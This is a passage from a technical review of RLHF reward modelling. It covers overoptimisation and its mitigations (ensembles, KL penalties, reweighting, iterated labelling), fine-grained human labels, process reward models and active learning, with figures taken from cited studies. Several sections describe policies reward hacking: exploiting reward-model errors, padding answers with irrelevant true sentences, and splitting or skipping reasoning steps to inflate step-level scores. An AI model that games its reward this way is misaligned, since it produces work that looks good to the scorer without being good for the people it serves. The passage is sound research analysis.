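Heavy tails therefore probably don't explain the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, but light tails alone don't prevent overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the gold reward is unbounded, and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, then the gold reward rises without limit as the penalty weakens. They suspect that independence is the assumption that fails in practice.

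In one of their examples, the gold reward follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model correctly scores every response more than one standard deviation from the average. For the mediocre responses in between, it makes normal errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. By our calculation, responses that score above 2 have an average gold reward of 0.57, but those that score above 4 average only 0.32, because 99.8% of them are mediocre responses with a large positive error. At extreme thresholds the average approaches 1 but never exceeds it, whereas the paper states that it approaches 0. Selecting for higher scores can therefore lower the average gold reward even though the reward model is unbiased.

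### Penalties on unfamiliar or disputed responses

A KL penalty discourages movement away from the starting policy, whether or not the reward model is reliable on the responses the policy moves towards. Several methods try to penalise only movement towards responses whose scores are doubtful. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) describes one that compares the reward model's internal features for a response with those for the starting policy's responses. The more these differ, the more it subtracts from the reward, so it can also penalise good responses that are unlike the starting policy's.

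Disagreement between the reward models in an ensemble can be used as a sign that a score may be unreliable. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple λ of the variance. Suppose the five models give one response scores of 3.0, 2.8, 3.1, 2.9 and 0.2, and all give another response 2.0. The mean favours the first response, 2.4 to 2.0, but the lowest score favours the second, 2.0 to 0.2, as does the variance penalty with λ at 0.5, 2.0 to 1.79.

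The gold standard was AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model, and 25% of its labels were flipped in the main tests to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, ensembles of small reward models raised the final gold score by up to about 75% compared with a single model. The gold score eventually fell when the ensemble's scores were averaged, but not when they were combined using either of the two cautious rules. In PPO, the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and they prevented it when combined with a KL coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2 to prevent overoptimisation, which also removed much of the improvement.

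Eisenstein and colleagues, who used human preference labels for two of their three tasks, got less encouraging results. Ensembles beat single models, and ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds beat those whose members, like Coste and colleagues', differed only in fine-tuning. But no ensemble corrected the mistakes that all its members made. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and those trained for helpfulness overused stock answer formats. A T5-XXL reward model and PaLM 2 scored these policies, so human judges didn't do the final evaluation here either.

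The noise model helps to separate what averaging does from what the penalty does. If one model's errors have variance σ², and any two models' errors have correlation c, the average of K models has an error variance of

σ² · (c + (1 − c)/K)

If five reward models each rank 65% of the policy's response pairs correctly and their errors are independent, their average ranks 77% correctly. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average ranks only 69% correctly. Averaging therefore raises accuracy on the policy's current responses to the extent that the models make different errors. Subtracting the variance of the models' rewards steers the policy away from all the responses they disagree on, including the good ones, and has no effect on errors that the models share.

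It is also hard to know how large the penalty should be. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, a theoretical paper without experiments, derive the three combination rules from a single formula:

adjusted reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β))

The average is over the models' scores r. The formula gives the mean score when β is very large and the lowest score when β is very small. If the scores are normally distributed, it reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which would fix λ at 1/(2β). With a β of 0.01, the KL coefficient that worked for Coste and colleagues in PPO, λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n. For the disputed response above, this λ gives a reward far below all five scores. Hahami and colleagues note that the normal approximation fails in this way when β is small,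 and that one may set λ and β separately. They also calculate that estimating the variance from five models gives a relative error of about 71%.

Staying close to familiar responses at first may make reward hacking worse later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models whose offline training was more conservative, which kept them closer to their reference policy, showed more reward hacking when they then trained on fresh responses. The study's scores came from an ensemble of three small reward models.

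### Reweighting the old comparisons

A developer can also retrain the reward model to fit the policy's current responses without buying new labels. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the fact that no reward model can match human preferences everywhere. Training produces the best fit for the responses in the data, and this need not be the best fit for the policy's later responses, even with unlimited labels. They therefore give each old comparison a weight:

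weight = product over both responses of (probability under the current policy / probability under the starting policy)

If both responses in a pair have become twice as likely under the current policy, the pair counts four times when the reward model is fitted. With enough data, this weighted fit provably approaches the best fit available for the current policy's responses. The possible error grows in proportion to the largest weight.

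The weights are very unstable for text. If every token in two 50-token summaries has become 10% more likely, the pair's weight is about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues therefore used a formula that caps the weights at 10, then raised the results to the power of 0.001. After this, no pair's weight could exceed 1.0023, and a pair that had become 10¹⁸ times less likely still had a weight of about 0.96. The correction they tested on language models was therefore much weaker than the one in the proof.

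The method still beat PPO in every setting. With Pythia 1B as the policy and the gold reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the method's summaries beat the reference summaries 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% for PPO. When GPT-4.1 nano both provided the training labels and judged the final summaries, the win rates were 70.4% and 57.0%.

Much of this gain may come not from reweighting but from measuring the KL penalty from the policy at the end of the previous stage instead of from the original policy. In a test with a single random seed, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons, PPO with only this change won 67.5%, and the full method won 71.7%. So about two thirds of the improvement came from letting the policy move further under the old reward model. The remaining four points are not much more than the 2.7-point spread between PPO runs with different seeds. The team also didn't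 test a reward model retrained without weights, which might help by itself because the policy hasn't yet learned to exploit its particular errors.

Ackermann and colleagues measured accuracy on the current policy's own samples only in a toy task where the policy chose points on a plane. The original reward model's accuracy fell quickly as the policy changed, and retraining with the unflattened weights restored it. It remains unclear how much accuracy the flattened weights restore in a language model. Reweighting also can't give the reward model information about a kind of answer missing from the old data.

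*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) also avoids new labels, by adapting the reward model to the policy's latest responses throughout PPO. It reports faster training and a higher true reward than with a fixed reward model. But without new labels, the reward model still has to score these responses based on judgements of older ones.

### New labels for the policy's own responses

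The most direct remedy is to sample responses from the current policy, have someone compare them and retrain the reward model. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this procedure, again with AlpacaFarm's 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human labellers. Each round added comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The policy had 410 million parameters and the main reward models had 70 million, which is small by current standards.

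In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point, and the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score had narrowed. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked best. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after the fourth.

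Pooling the rounds also quadruples the number of comparisons, which would probably help even if they all came from the starting policy. The first round had only 1,000 comparisons, and reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments needed about 2,000 to clearly beat chance. A variant that used only the latest round's comparisons gives better evidence that fresh responses help. Its reward model had no more data than the first round's, yet the policy did clearly better than in the first round. Wolf and colleagues ran this variant with four random seeds, half as many as the others.

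Restarting the policy from its original state in every round gave the best results. A policy that continued from the latest one instead failed to recover from overoptimisation, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. An accurate reward model is of limited use to a policy that has almost stopped producing good responses, because an update can only reinforce what the policy samples. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds brought no significant gain over using the latest one, although it worked better with reward models of 160 million parameters.

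New labels go out of date too. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of the two models' scores. In every round, the distributions became more similar while the policy's responses resembled the latest data, then diverged again as the policy kept changing.

In the example with the flawed responses, the reward model needs pairs that set a flawed response against a decent one to correct its error. These pairs are scarce before training, common partway through, and scarce again once the policy has overoptimised. Among 1,000 pairs from the starting policy, a developer can expect only two. When flawed responses make up 13% of the output, more than a fifth of all pairs are of this kind, and at 50% half of them are. When flawed responses make up 96% of the output, only 8% of pairs are of this kind, because most pairs contain two flawed responses.

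## Whether finer-grained human labels improve the reward model and the policy

A developer who pays for new comparisons can also ask annotators for more detail, which helps only if training uses it. Annotators might rate how much better one response is than the other, score several qualities separately, mark the passages they object to, or judge each step of a chain of reasoning.

| Label | What the annotator adds | How it enters training |
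|---|---|---|
| Strength of preference | A rating such as "slightly better" or "much better" | A margin or a weight in the reward model's loss |
| Separate qualities | One score for correctness, another for coherence, and so on | Several outputs from one reward model, or several reward models |
| Marked passages | The place and kind of each error | A reward at the end of each passage |
| Reasoning steps | A verdict on each step | A reward for each step, or one score that combines the steps |

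### Strength of preference

For *Llama 2* (2023), a family of language models from Meta, annotators picked the better of two responses and rated it significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better. The team then subtracted a margin m, larger for stronger preferences, inside the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m)

With the margin, a score difference of m gives the same loss as a tie does without it, so the reward model has to score strongly preferred responses further above the rejected ones. Accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons rose from 62.5% to 62.9% with margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four ratings, and to 63.0% with margins a third as large. The gain was greatest on "significantly better" pairs, where the larger margins raised accuracy from 79.1% to 80.7%. The test set had 1,000 pairs from each of 14 weekly batches, so each average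 has a standard error of at least 0.4 points and the overall gain may be mostly noise.

This test evaluated only the reward model, not a policy trained with it. The team also found that margins pushed scores towards two extremes, and warned that PPO can be sensitive to such shifts. Wider gaps between scores mean higher reward variance, which Razin and colleagues argue could speed up policy training, but the policy would also pick up the reward model's mistakes faster.

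Meta removed the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). As the Llama 2 policy improved, annotators rated many more pairs as only negligibly different, and the margin for those pairs is zero. Lambert notes that using strength ratings has not become standard practice.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, tried using the ratings more simply. They multiplied the plain loss by the annotators' rating m, which ran from 1 (slightly better) to 3 (much better). The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the two scores apart when m is 3.

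| Current score difference | Plain loss | Margin of 3 | Weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (wrong order) | 0.73 | 0.98 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

Training with the margin keeps widening the gap between two responses' scores after the reward model has clearly separated them, which is consistent with the extreme scores in Llama 2. With the weight, most of the update comes from strong preferences that the model still gets wrong.

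Trained on the same 6,766 pairs, reward models with 70 billion parameters scored 91.5 on RewardBench with the plain loss, 91.5 with the margin and 92.7 with the weight. When training started from a model that already predicted helpfulness ratings, the scores were 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The weight added about a point over the plain loss both times. But in the experiment by Frick and colleagues, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with people's votes on policies. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a later project from the same company, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) call the benchmark no longer relevant, partly because its correct maths answers are formatted differently from its wrong ones.

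A policy trained with the best of the 2024 reward models scored 85.0 on the Arena Hard benchmark, but it isn't possible to tell from that score alone how much the strength ratings contributed. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that margins improve both reward accuracy and downstream tasks, but it derives the margins from the reward model's own confidence to avoid the cost of human ratings.

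### Separate scores for each quality

A response with one false sentence can be clear, well organised and wrong. With separate scores, an annotator can rate it high for coherence and low for correctness. A reward model with one output (a "head") per quality learns to predict each rating by minimising the squared error:

loss = Σ_k (predicted score for quality k − human score for quality k)²

Wang and colleagues used ratings from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on all five scored 92.4 on RewardBench, while one trained on helpfulness alone scored 93.0. The five-quality model did better only on the benchmark's hard chat comparisons (85.5 against 84.2). Annotators probably considered correctness and coherence when they rated helpfulness, so the other ratings may have added little.

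The annotators also explained their preferences in writing. A language model trained to write such an explanation before naming the better response scored 88.1, while a version trained to name the better response without explaining it scored 90.0. The explanations can help a developer understand the labels, but they did not make the reward model more accurate in this test.

Separate reward models make more sense when qualities conflict. Meta trained one for helpfulness and one for safety, with separate annotation guidelines. The helpfulness model ranked 63.2% of helpfulness comparisons correctly, compared with 56.2% for the safety model. On safety comparisons, the safety model ranked 64.5% correctly, compared with 62.8% for the helpfulness model. *Llama 2* suggests that a single model would have struggled to learn both standards, but this comparison doesn't include a model trained equally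 on both.

Someone still has to combine several scores into one reward, usually with a weighted sum. The weights determine how much correctness the policy can give up for completeness, and annotators' ratings don't specify these weights.

### One false sentence

Marked passages give the policy a reward where an error occurs. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, illustrate this with an answer to the question of whether water boils more quickly at high altitudes. The answer begins by claiming, falsely, that water takes longer to boil there. It then says, correctly, that water boils at a lower temperature at high altitudes. An ordinary reward model gives the whole answer −0.35, paid at the last token. Three specialised reward models give these rewards instead:

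| Passage | Relevance | Factuality | Completeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False opening sentence | +0.3 | −0.5 | – | −0.2 |
| True closing sentence | +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 (whole answer) | +1.1 |

The policy receives each reward at the last token of the passage that earned it:

reward at token t = Σ_k w_k · R_k(passage ending at t) − β · log(π / π_ref)

R_k is the reward model's score for quality k, and w_k is the weight on that score. For relevance and factuality, R_k is +1 if the model detects no error and −1 if it detects one. The last term is the KL penalty, applied token by token.

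Suppose that the policy opens with the false sentence half the time and always closes with the true one, and that a correct opening raises the score by 1 under either method. With a single score per answer, the false version gets −0.35 and the correct version 0.65, for an average of 0.15. RLOO then gives the false version an advantage of about −0.5 and applies it to every token, including those in the true sentence. This misplaced penalty adds noise, but it averages out over many samples because any other continuation of the false sentence would receive it too.

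PPO can locate the error even from a single score if its value network, which predicts the reward still to come, is accurate. Once the policy has written the false sentence, the prediction drops from 0.15 to −0.35, and PPO attributes this drop to the false sentence alone. Passage-level rewards therefore make PPO less dependent on the value network, which may be inaccurate. Because of memory limits, Wu and colleagues used a value network smaller than the policy in both of their experiments, which may have increased the benefit of passage-level rewards.

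### Marked passages from reward to policy

In one experiment, Wu and colleagues varied only the timing of the reward. They trained GPT-2 Large to continue web text without toxic language, with the toxicity classifier Perspective as the reward model. One policy received a single reward for low toxicity at the end of the text, while another received a reward after each sentence equal to the drop in toxicity since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the second policy got no extra information about quality.

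Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also produced slightly more fluent text. The two runs used different KL coefficients, chosen to give similar fluency, and Perspective supplied both the rewards and the evaluation scores. Even so, the result suggests that much of the benefit of passage-level rewards comes from their timing, which a developer can sometimes improve without new labels.

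Their other experiment used human labels. T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, learned from 1,000 human-written answers to ambiguous factual questions and then answered about 2,850 more questions. For each question, workers marked irrelevant or repeated text, false or unverifiable statements and missing information in one answer, and then corrected it. Chen and colleagues later reused this dataset. As a baseline, the same group of workers compared four answers to each question. Both tasks took about six minutes per question and paid $1.65 on average, so the two kinds of labels cost the same to collect.

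The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, the relevance model classified 69.6% of clauses correctly, and the completeness model ranked 70.9% of pairs correctly. The baseline preference model ranked 57.2% of its pairs correctly. These figures don't show that finer labels made the reward models better, because each model had a different task. About 68% of the sentences in the factuality training data contained no error, so a model that never predicted an error would be right about 68% of the time on similar data. The pairs for the completeness model came from an automatic comparison of sampled answers with the workers' corrections, which may be easier to predict than people's overall preferences.

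Workers found fewer errors of each kind in answers from the policies trained with PPO on the specialised rewards than in answers from those trained on the preference model. In 200 pairs of answers, they judged the specialised-reward answer more complete in 19.5% and less complete in 9.5%. But they used the same definitions of error that had shaped the specialised rewards, which favours that method. When workers judged overall quality, they preferred the specialised-reward answer in 30.5% of pairs (61) and the baseline in 24.5% (49), with the rest tied. A gap this large would arise by chance more than a quarter of the time. At equal cost, detailed labels clearly reduced the kinds of error people had marked, but there is at most weak evidence that they improved answers overall.

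*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) does not use a reward model. Annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in long answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and ticked reasons from a list. The same model then rewrote the disliked passages one at a time, from left to right. Each new version of the answer and the one before it formed a preference pair for training with methods similar to DPO.

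People compared the trained policies on 40 new prompts. The policy trained on the rewrites reached an Elo score of 1,634, against 1,465 for one trained on ordinary comparisons, which implies that people would prefer its answers about 73% of the time. Only 263 votes were shared among seven models, so the 95% interval for the gap is wide, from 4 to 247 points. The rewrites supplied 1,303 pairs and the comparisons 277, but this difference wasn't the main cause of the gap, since a policy trained on only 277 pairs of rewrites scored 1,620.

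The rewriting may explain part of the gain, because the model produced improved answers that were not in the ordinary comparisons. The team had not yet tested letting the model criticise its own answers without human highlights. So the result supports combining human highlights with automatic rewriting, but doesn't show how much the highlights contributed.

Written comments can also become passage-level rewards. *Text2Grad* (2025) matches each phrase of a critique to the words it describes and trains a reward model to score those words. Other methods need no finer labels. *Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) learns scores for sentences from preferences between whole responses. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) trains a reward model so that its score for an unfinished response predicts the score of the finished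 one, and then uses it as PPO's value network. In the boiling-water example, such a model's score would fall as soon as the false sentence ended. These last two methods are the natural alternatives to human marks because they improve the timing of the reward without extra annotation.

### Marks on each reasoning step

In mathematics, one wrong step can invalidate a solution, and a wrong argument can still end in the right answer. Outcome supervision labels only the final answer, while process supervision labels the steps and produces a process reward model.

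*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how step labels affect the policy as well as the reward model. Annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions that a 70-billion-parameter model wrote for primary school maths problems. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. An outcome reward model learned instead from automatic checks of the final answers in 96 sampled solutions per problem.

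The team trained the policy with expert iteration, in which the policy learns to imitate the best of many samples, as selected by a reward model. The outcome model selected whole solutions, while the process model selected the best next step at each point. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Policy and reward model | Wrong answer, one attempt | Wrong answer, reward model chooses among 96 | Faulty reasoning behind a correct answer |
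|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL, outcome labels | 41.1 | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Before RL, step labels | 41.1 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| After RL, outcome labels | 31.2 | 12.7 | 3.4 |
| After RL, step labels | 34.4 | 12.9 | 3.8 |

Step labels gave a small advantage in choosing among solutions before reinforcement learning, but not after it. The single-attempt column is the best test of the policy itself, because the reward model doesn't choose among solutions there. The outcome-trained policy did 3.2 points better in that column, but with 1,319 test problems, the gap could be due to chance. People judged the reasoning in the last column on 200 problems per model, and their disagreements leave wide uncertainty around each figure.

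The outcome model seems to have learned to check steps without step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time and with its own training labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer, and caution that this may be specific to mathematics. The process model started from the outcome model's weights, so the experiment measured what a small set of human step labels adds to a large supply of free outcome labels. The step labels made no detectable difference to the trained policy.

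In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected far more labels on harder problems. Their dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. The process model, built on GPT-4, predicts the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score a solution. Choosing among up to 1,860 solutions per problem, it solved 78.2% of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from for each, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

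The two large reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison with smaller ones. They used the large process model instead of human annotators to label the same solutions both step by step and as a whole. Reward models trained on the step labels chose better solutions at every dataset size. This is good evidence that step labels carry more information per solution, at least when a model supplies them. Lightman and colleagues think this difference also explains the results of Uesato and colleagues, since a few step labels can work about as well as many outcome labels.

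The experiments go no further than best-of-n, because the team deliberately left reinforcement learning for later. Malik and colleagues showed in their experiments that success in best-of-n guarantees little about a policy trained with PPO.

### Choosing which solutions to label

A process reward model learns little from obvious mistakes, so Lightman and colleagues showed annotators mostly "convincing wrong-answer" solutions, which the current model rated highly even though their final answers were wrong. Apart from occasional grading errors, the model must have scored at least one step incorrectly in each of these solutions.

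"Let's Verify Step by Step" estimated the benefit of choosing which solutions to label in a simulation, again with the large process model as the labeller. A small model, trained on one solution per problem, scored 1,000 solutions for each problem. Of the solutions selected for labelling, 80% were the wrong ones that the small model rated highest, and 20% were the highest-rated of the remainder. This selection made labels about 2.6 times as efficient as choosing solutions at random, judging by the slopes of lines fitted to performance at different dataset sizes. The largest selected dataset performed slightly below its line, perhaps because it included 200 of every 1,000 solutions, which left little room to be selective.

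The figure of 2.6 counts labels rather than hours of work, and a person might need longer to find the mistake in a convincing solution, which probably hides it well. The method also relies on an answer key to reveal where the process model is wrong, and most preference comparisons have no such key. When the team retrained the selecting model between rounds, training became unstable for reasons they could not diagnose, and the resulting reward models were no better. They had nevertheless retrained it between rounds when collecting the human labels, because testing the alternatives at full scale would have cost too much.

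### Trouble with step-level rewards in reinforcement learning

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its reasoning model R1 and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which traces how research projects developed, summarises the laboratory's reasons. Steps in general reasoning are hard to define, and it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is right. A learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", in DeepSeek's words, and needs repeated retraining. Because these are a developer's reasons rather than measurements, they don't show how a process reward model with better labels would have performed.

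Reward hacking also occurs without step-level rewards. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes it with the helpfulness reward model, where the policy can earn high scores while getting worse at complex reasoning. But step-level rewards give a policy more scores to exploit, and the way the scores are combined can create further loopholes. Suppose a process model gives each of five steps a score of 0.9. If the policy's reward is the sum, it earns 4.5, and it can earn 9 by splitting the same argument into ten steps that each score 0.9. If the reward is the product, as in the work of Lightman and colleagues, the same split lowers it from 0.59 to 0.35, which encourages the policy to skip steps. Taking the lowest score gives 0.9 either way, but doesn't reflect how many steps are doubtful.

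The passage-level rewards of Wu and colleagues have a similar weakness. A true but irrelevant sentence of one clause loses 0.3 for relevance and gains 0.5 for factuality, so adding it raises the total reward by 0.2. The reward models partly offset one another. Removing the relevance model made answers about three quarters longer, as the policy copied text from the source passages, and nearly tripled the completeness score. Removing the factuality model made answers shorter and more relevant but added many more false statements. A developer who uses several rewards has to choose weights that balance these effects, which the team did with a grid search.

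Researchers have recently tended to distrust learned step scores. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that policies trained directly on these scores can exploit systematic flaws in them without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the scores with programmed checks wherever the form of a step allows it.

Human step labels have also become less common because automatic substitutes are cheap. *MM-PRM* (2025) explains that a developer can sample many continuations from a step and count how many reach the correct answer. If 12 of 16 do, the step scores 0.75. This score estimates whether the policy can still succeed from that step, which isn't quite the same as whether the step is correct, because a policy may recover from a mistake or fail after a correct step.

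### Annotator time and agreement

Detailed labels needn't take much longer than comparisons. CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators spent 455 seconds on a pair of answers when they highlighted passages, gave reasons and chose the better answer, and 419 seconds when they only chose. Much of the time in both cases goes on reading two long answers. For short answers, the extra work would probably be a larger share of the total.

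Time per item also leaves out some of the work. Workers in the experiment by Wu and colleagues could consult a human-written answer, which takes about 15 minutes to write. They had these answers for both kinds of annotation, so the comparison remains fair, but marking errors might take longer than six minutes for a developer without them. The researchers also used a qualification test to choose their 15 workers from about 70 applicants.

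How much more step labels cost than outcome labels depends on whether an answer key exists. Lightman and colleagues had annotators stop at the first mistake. Without a key, an annotator has to find a mistake to know that a solution is wrong, so a step label costs about the same as an outcome label. With a key, outcome labels need no annotators. The MATH problems have a key, so the advantage of step labels in those experiments is per solution, not per dollar.

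Whether people agree less on fine distinctions depends on what they are asked. The table measures agreement with κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. We corrected the published percentages for the two values marked "about", using the error rates in the same dataset.

| Judgement | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Which of two long answers is better (CH-Wang and colleagues) | κ = 0.47 |
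| Exactly which passages are good or bad (CH-Wang and colleagues) | Negligible |
| Whether a clause is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent (Wu and colleagues) | 83%, κ about 0.66 |
| Whether a sentence contains a factual error (Wu and colleagues) | 92% |
| Whether an answer is complete (Wu and colleagues) | 85%, κ about 0.60 |
| Which response is better and by how much, before filtering (HelpSteer2-Preference) | κ = 0.49 |
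| The same, after filtering | κ = 0.88 |

People rarely highlight the same words, but they often agree on whether a sentence contains a defined kind of error. Wu and colleagues report higher agreement on each of their error types than on overall comparisons, and they trained their reward models on clauses and sentences because annotators disagreed about exactly where errors began and ended. CH-Wang and colleagues add that their annotators did not have to mark everything they noticed, so a missing highlight doesn't imply approval. A reward model that treated every unmarked passage as good would learn from many false labels.

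The κ values in the table are not strictly comparable, because the one for strength ratings penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Filtering also accounts for much of the high agreement in published strength ratings. For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people rated most pairs. The team kept the three most similar ratings for each pair and discarded the pair if even those were far apart, as with ratings of −3, −1, 2 and 3. Choosing the most similar ratings raises agreement even among people who answer at random.

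The larger HelpSteer3-Preference dataset, with 40,476 pairs, used similar rules and reached a κ of 0.89, but its ratings still differ between annotation companies. Annotators from one company mostly chose "better", while those from another, who handled the multilingual prompts, more often gave ratings that averaged near zero. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained people differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. If training caused the difference, a margin based on these ratings would partly reflect which company supplied the label.

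None of the comparisons here involving strength ratings or per-quality scores holds annotation cost equal. Each uses the same pairs with different losses or different sets of ratings. HelpSteer collected three to five ratings per pair, and the same budgets would have paid for a single choice on at least three times as many pairs. These experiments do not show which use of the money would have produced the better reward model.

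## How active learning chooses which comparisons to label

A developer can afford to label only a small share of the possible comparisons. Active learning uses the labels collected so far to choose which comparisons to label next. Methods differ in how they estimate the reward model's uncertainty and in what they aim to achieve. Some try to learn as much as possible about people's preferences, while others try to find the best responses.

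### One round of the loop

Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, repeat these steps:

1. Draw 32 prompts at random from a public dataset of requests for help.
2. Sample 100 candidate responses to each prompt from Gemini Nano, a small language model.
3. Score the candidates with the current reward model and estimate how uncertain the scores are.
4. Use an acquisition function to select two of the 100 candidates.
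5. Obtain a label for each of the 32 pairs.
6. Add the labels to a store of the latest 3,200 comparisons, update the reward model and start again.

Dwaracherla and colleagues simulated human annotators with a reward model built on Gemini Pro and fitted to human preference data. They drew each choice at random with the Bradley-Terry probability, so the simulated annotator sometimes preferred the response with the lower score. They kept the policy, the much smaller Gemini Nano, fixed and used the reward model trained on these labels only to pick the best of 100 Nano samples.

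Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, also update the policy in every round. Their policy, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts. A separate reward model, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, labels one pair per prompt. The team then updates both the policy and the reward model they are training before the next batch, so new labels always compare responses from the current policy.

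### Choosing prompts and choosing pairs

Both these loops pick prompts at random and select only the two responses to compare. They still have many pairs to choose from, since 100 candidate responses form 4,950 and 16 form 120.

In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun (2026) instead start from a pool in which every prompt already has exactly two responses, so choosing a pair means choosing a prompt. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024) choose pairs in two stages. They first draw a large batch of prompts and keep the ones on which the policy's answers vary most. They then generate a pair of responses to each remaining prompt and send the highest-scoring pairs to the annotator, which was GPT-4 in their experiments.

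Choosing prompts avoids labelling comparisons for requests that the reward model already handles well. But it also changes the mix of prompts in the training data, which may no longer match the requests that users make. Choosing only the responses keeps the original mix.

*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) also allows comparisons across prompts, in which an annotator judges whether an answer to one question is better than an answer to a different question. The Bradley-Terry formula applies unchanged. Part of the information in these labels is about how scores for different prompts relate, which does not directly help a policy, but the labels can still help the reward model learn which features people value in any answer.

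### Estimating uncertainty

When a single reward model gives a pair a probability of 50%, people may be evenly split, or the existing labels may cover no similar responses. More labels help only in the second case, where the uncertainty is called epistemic. To tell the two cases apart, a developer needs several reward models that all fit the existing labels. If their predictions for a pair differ, those labels are not enough to determine the probability.

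An ensemble is the most direct way to get several models. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) used one to select pairs of clips of an agent's behaviour to label. With language models, an ensemble requires training and storing several very large networks. Disagreement between the members also cannot reveal a mistake that they all share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such mistakes in the ensembles they tested.

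An epistemic neural network costs less. It takes an extra input z, and each value of z gives a different reward function. In the simplest version, z is the number of a "head", a small network that turns the output of a shared language model (the backbone) into a score. Asghari and colleagues use an ensemble of such heads. Dwaracherla and colleagues leave the backbone fixed and train only the small network on top of it, with this loss:

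loss = λ · (distance of the weights from their random starting values) + average over z of the Bradley-Terry loss

The λ term preserves differences between the reward functions where labels are scarce. Suppose that each head has one weight w, starts at its own random value w₀ and minimises λ(w − w₀)² plus the squared errors on n noisy labels with average ȳ. The solution is

w = (λw₀ + nȳ) / (λ + n)

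Differences between the heads therefore shrink to λ/(λ + n) of their original size after n relevant labels. With λ at 10, they halve after 10 labels and fall to a tenth after 90. Under matching assumptions, an exact Bayesian calculation would still leave 32% of the original uncertainty after 90 labels, because it also allows for noise in the labels. Heads trained on the same labels can therefore agree too soon. The bootstrap, which trains each head on its own random resample of the labels, restores some of the missing variation.

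Bayesian methods for the last layer need only one network. The reward is a weighted sum of the features φ that the network computes for a prompt and response, r = η · φ, and only the weights η are treated as uncertain. If Δφ is the difference between two responses' features and I is the Fisher information matrix, which summarises what the labels reveal about η, then approximately

variance of the reward difference = Δφᵀ I⁻¹ Δφ

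According to Liu and colleagues, a Llama model with 7 billion parameters has 4,096 such features, so the matrix I has about 17 million entries. A similar matrix for all 7 billion parameters would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries.

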